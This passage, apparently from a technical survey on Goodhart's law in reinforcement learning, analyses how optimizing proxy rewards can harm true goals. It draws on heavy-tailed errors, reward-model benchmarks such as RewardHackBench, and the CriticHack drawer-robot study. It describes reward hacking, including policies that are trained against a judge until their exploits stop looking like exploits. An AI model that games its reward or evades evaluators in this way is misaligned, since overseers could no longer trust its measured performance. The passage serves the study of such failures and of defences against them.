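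On the way down, the correlation is negative. An option with a low goal value needs a larger error to pass the threshold, and under a power law, the larger the error needed, the further the option is expected to overshoot the threshold. Here, the expected measured value of an option that passes is $m + (m-g)/1.5$, where $m$ is the threshold and $g$ is the option's goal value. At a threshold of 3, that is 5.0 for a worthless option ($g = 0$) and 4.3 for a perfect one ($g = 1$), so picking the highest scores among the options that pass favours the worthless ones.

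In this example, the strong form erases all the gains from selection but doesn't push the goal below its starting average. The goal can fall below that average when the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the worst options have the thickest error tails, so the expected goal falls without limit even though the error averages zero and has the same small variance at every goal value.

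Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the error is independent of the goal and find that an error with a thinner tail can then reduce the goal more. In one of their examples, the goal averages 1 before selection. At a threshold of 100, it averages about 0.0001 with one error distribution and 0.000001 with another whose tail is thinner. The thickness of the tail therefore determines how selection affects the goal only if the two are independent.

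They also show that a low correlation can wrongly suggest that optimizing the proxy harms the goal. If the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more, the correlation among the top options tends to zero while the goal keeps rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case *benign*, and they define the other forms by what happens to the goal. Under their definitions, the power-law example above is weak because the goal doesn't fall to its minimum. A report of "strong" Goodhart effects is therefore ambiguous unless it states which definition it uses.

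For heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that selection may become harmful once the selected fraction is smaller than about $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation over all options. By this rule of thumb, a correlation of 0.9 allows keeping as little as the top 48%, and a correlation of 0.99 the top 14%. Keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule can be far too strict. In one of their examples, where the goal is also heavy-tailed, harm began only when selection kept about one option in four million.

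Their simulated recommender system shows how large the damage can be. The system adjusts its recommendations to a user's feedback, but the user's tastes drift towards what it recommends, and the measure underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The highest score on the goal was 56,539, but the version with the highest score on the measure (61,099) scored only 986 on the goal.

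Limiting the distance from the starting policy doesn't necessarily prevent reward hacking. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that with heavy-tailed errors, some policies get arbitrarily high proxy reward but no more true reward than the starting policy, with almost no KL divergence from it. Suppose the starting model gives an answer with proxy reward $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, and a new policy gives it with probability $1/t$. The average proxy reward rises by about 1 for any large $t$. The KL divergence is about 0.006 when $t$ is 1,000 and about 0.00001 when $t$ is a million, so it shrinks as the hack becomes more extreme. If the starting probability were $e^{-t}$ instead, which is light-tailed, the divergence would stay close to 1.

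Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for language and found that the rewards looked light-tailed. An adversarial search found high-scoring text, but the language model was so unlikely to write it that getting it to do so 1% of the time would take 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the reward by only about 0.02. This is reassuring about those two models, but a light-tailed reward only suggests a light-tailed error, and they expect that real errors are not independent of the true reward.

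Designers should collect some of their true scores on the outputs with the highest proxy scores, because a random sample of ordinary outputs would almost never include the errors that matter.

### Averages that hide a category

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces RewardHackBench, a benchmark that tests whether reward models resist hacking. Each item pairs a good answer with a hacked one of similar length, and the reward model passes if it scores the good answer higher. The hacks fall into 13 categories, such as invented authority, missing steps in an argument, and *hedge stripping*, which removes appropriate caveats. Eight reward models averaged between 67.53% and 84.07%, compared with 50% for guessing. The table compares two of them.

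| Reward model | Average over all pairs | Hedge stripping |
|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama-3.2 (3B) | 74.15% | 21.43% |
| InternLM2-reward (1.8B) | 70.01% | 74.29% |

A designer who chose by the average would pick the first model. That would be a serious mistake for a product that gives legal advice, because this model scores the answer without caveats higher almost four times out of five, so training would reward the policy for dropping them. The average barely reflects this because hedge stripping makes up only about 7% of the test pairs. Even if the first model had failed on all of them, its average would still have been about 72.6%.

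Reporting the worst category beside the average solves this problem but introduces a smaller one, because the lowest of several measured rates can be low by chance. The percentages imply that the hedge-stripping category has about 70 pairs. If a model's true rate were 75% in all 13 categories, with 70 pairs in each, its lowest measured rate would still average about 66%. Chance can't explain 21%, but it could explain many less extreme results, so each rate should be reported with its number of cases.

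A rising success rate can hide a growing category of failures. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The proxy was Robometer, a reward model that judges camera images. As a control, they trained other robots on the simulator's record of whether the task was completed.

| Outcome | Before training | Trained on Robometer | Trained on task completion |
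|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the right drawer | 17.2% | 27.4% | 31.1% |
| Opens only the wrong drawer | 14.1% | 25.0% | 15.7% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 47.6% | 53.2% |

If the true return counts only successes, Robometer training looks like an improvement, because successes rose by 10.2 points. But failures where the robot opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. Counting other failures as harmless, training made the robot worse if opening the wrong drawer does more than 0.94 times as much harm as a success does good. Wrong-drawer failures also rose on a physical robot, from 8.3% to 24.2% of trials.

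Checking the reward model's accuracy beforehand would not have revealed the problem. Before training, Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85.0% of the time. Against wrong-drawer failures alone, the figure was 53.9%, barely better than guessing. The overall figure is a weighted average, and wrong-drawer episodes were only 17% of all failures:

$$0.17 \times 0.539 + 0.83 \times 0.914 \approx 0.850.$$

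If Robometer had ranked every wrong-drawer failure above every success, the overall figure would still have been about 0.76.

Luo and colleagues propose a test that designers can run before training. Training under a KL penalty makes episodes with higher reward more probable and the others less probable. A small amount of training therefore makes an outcome more common if its average reward is above that of the episodes it can replace. In the drawer task, Robometer gave wrong-drawer failures an average reward of 0.61 and successes 0.64, while the average over all episodes was 0.32. The test therefore predicted that both outcomes would become more common, and both did.

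This test gave the right answer in all nine studies, including seven where the prediction was made before training. It needs 120 to 512 labelled episodes from the untrained policy, while a single training run uses 5,040 episodes. However, the studies cover only two tasks, and someone has to think of the category before labelling it.

### Drops that come from noise

Drop height uses the highest score in a run, and the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high. Suppose the true return never changes, and each checkpoint's measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. This is about the error from testing on 100 questions when the model gets half of them right. On average, the measured drop height will be:

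| Checkpoints saved | Expected drop height when nothing has changed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.13 |

The false drop therefore grows with the number of checkpoints. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of how to correct for this kind of bias in randomised experiments, found that the bias is largest when samples are small, noise is high and the candidates are nearly tied. Checkpoints on a flat training curve are nearly tied. The study also warns that some corrections overshoot, which here would hide a real drop.

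The table overstates the problem when all checkpoints answer the same questions. An easy set of questions then raises every score, and the shared part of the error cancels out when the checkpoints are compared. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) measured this in comparisons of automated machine-learning tools. With up to 80 candidates scored on the same data, the actual bias was 0.27 percentage points, while a standard formula gave an upper bound of 1.30. Part of the difference is because the two figures measure slightly different things.

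Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, show that an apparent peak can be mostly noise. They took 75 completed training runs of language models, which learned from worked examples instead of rewards, and split each test set in half. The checkpoint that scored best on one half beat the final checkpoint by 1.33 percentage points on that half, but by only 0.05 points on the other (95% interval −0.22 to 0.34). This lead is the drop height, so almost all of the apparent drop disappeared on questions not used to pick the checkpoint.

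Designers reporting a drop height should choose the peak on one set of episodes and measure the fall on another. This estimate is cautious because, if noise leads them to pick the wrong checkpoint, they will measure the fall from below the true peak and understate the drop. More test data reduces both errors. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, describes a 36-question evaluation whose results changed order when it grew to 500 questions. For a model that gets half the answers right, the standard error is about 8 percentage points with 36 questions and 2 with 500.

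Training runs also differ, so designers need several runs with different random seeds. They should compute the drop height of each run before averaging. Suppose one run scores 0.2, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.3 at four checkpoints and another scores 0.2, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.3. Each drops by 0.5 from its peak, but the average of the two curves peaks at 0.55 and falls by only 0.25.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found that researchers typically use only 3 to 10 runs per task and often report a single average without an uncertainty interval. Some report the highest score during training and others the final score, and this difference can reverse a comparison. The game-playing algorithm DER was far ahead of another, CURL, when both were scored using CURL's procedure, although CURL had seemed better before.

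Agarwal and colleagues recommend the *interquartile mean*, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results. It is sensible for comparing algorithms, because a few lucky runs can't dominate it, but it is a bad severity index. If 16 of 20 runs end at 0.8 and the other 4 collapse to 0, the mean is 0.64, but the interquartile mean is 0.8 because it leaves out all the collapsed runs. They also recommend showing the share of runs above each possible score, which reveals the collapse.

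Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, explain that the usual confidence interval isn't valid for a candidate picked because it scored best, and they offer a correction. With few runs, the type of interval also matters. In an example from *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), detecting a difference between two algorithms took 30 runs with one kind of interval and as many as 1,000 with another. The first kind can fail when the sample is too small, so a narrow interval from a handful of runs is weak evidence that the algorithm is consistent.

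### When the index becomes the target

When designers use a severity index to choose between rewards, models or training methods, the index becomes a proxy itself, and this section's points about selection apply to it. Suppose they compare 50 training methods, and that true severity and the index's error both follow bell curves with the same spread across methods. On average, the method with the best index will look better than the typical method by 3.2 standard deviations of true severity, but will be only 1.6 better. With heavy-tailed errors, its real advantage could be close to zero.

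*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that when developers try several configurations on a language-model benchmark and report the best score, that score is consistently too high.

Reward-model benchmarks exist largely to help people choose a reward model. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) says that a good benchmark should correlate well with the trained policy's performance, so that it can be a "reliable proxy" for making that choice. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policy trained on it. Reward models with similar accuracy led to quite different policies.

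People can also improve an index without improving the system. A team under pressure to report a small drop height could save fewer checkpoints and miss the peak. A team evaluated on its exploit rate could train the model against the judge until its exploits no longer look like exploits. The best protection is a second measure that nobody uses for selection or looks at until the choice is final. This measure would have its own episodes and, if possible, a different source of true scores. If the designers then choose again, they need fresh data.

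### The case for one number

Despite these problems, some uses require a single number. A decision to deploy is yes or no, so someone has to weigh a higher success rate against more wrong drawers opened. Without a formula, the person deciding does this privately, and nobody else can check the weights. An automatic alarm needs a threshold on some quantity, and a buyer comparing ten models needs a ranking.

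There is also some evidence that a single number helps people decide. In a study by Muslimani and colleagues, practitioners picked the better reward function much more often when they saw a single coefficient. Karwowski and colleagues found that their five measures of a training curve largely agreed, so choosing one lost little information in their simulated worlds. But neither experiment tested the situations in which a single number is most dangerous, such as when disasters are rare or a model has been trained to score well on that number.

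A reasonable compromise is to fix the formula before seeing the results, publish its components, and add conditions that must be met whatever the average. For a legal assistant, one condition might be that the reward model must beat chance in every category of hack. Choosing the formula is still a value judgement, as with the squared shortfall, but the published components let readers recompute the index with different weights.

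### A reporting template

Wahi recommends reporting the proxy and true returns separately, even when a study also gives their gap, and stating what the "true" score measures. The table adds the other items this section calls for. The household robot's entries are invented where the running example has no figure.

| Item | What to report | Household robot |
|---|---|---|
| Both returns | Final proxy and true return, with units and attainable ranges | Proxy 90 (range 0 to 100), true 16 (range 0 to 50) |
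| The curve | Both returns at every checkpoint, and how the designers chose the peak | True return of 40 at checkpoint 3 on the days used to choose it, 38 on fresh days; drop height from fresh days 0.44 |
| Variation between runs | The result of each training run | Five runs ended at 12, 15, 16, 18 and 19 |
| Reference values | The return with no agent, with random actions and from a control run | 20, 10 and 42 |
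| Distribution of losses | The share of bad episodes, how bad they are, and exploits by category | 60% of days average 24 and 40% average 4; the robot dumps dirt on most of the bad days |
| Source of the true score | Who or what produces it, and what it leaves out | The owner's rating after a daily walk through the home, which doesn't include looking under furniture |
| Error of the true score | Random error, known biases and any correction for judge error | Two ratings of the same day typically differ by 3 points; nobody has tested for bias |

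The distribution of losses shows that the robot improves the home on three days out of five and ruins it on the other two, so the designers should first find out what sets off the dumping. The average alone, 16 compared with 20 for no robot, suggests a mediocre robot that the owner should return.
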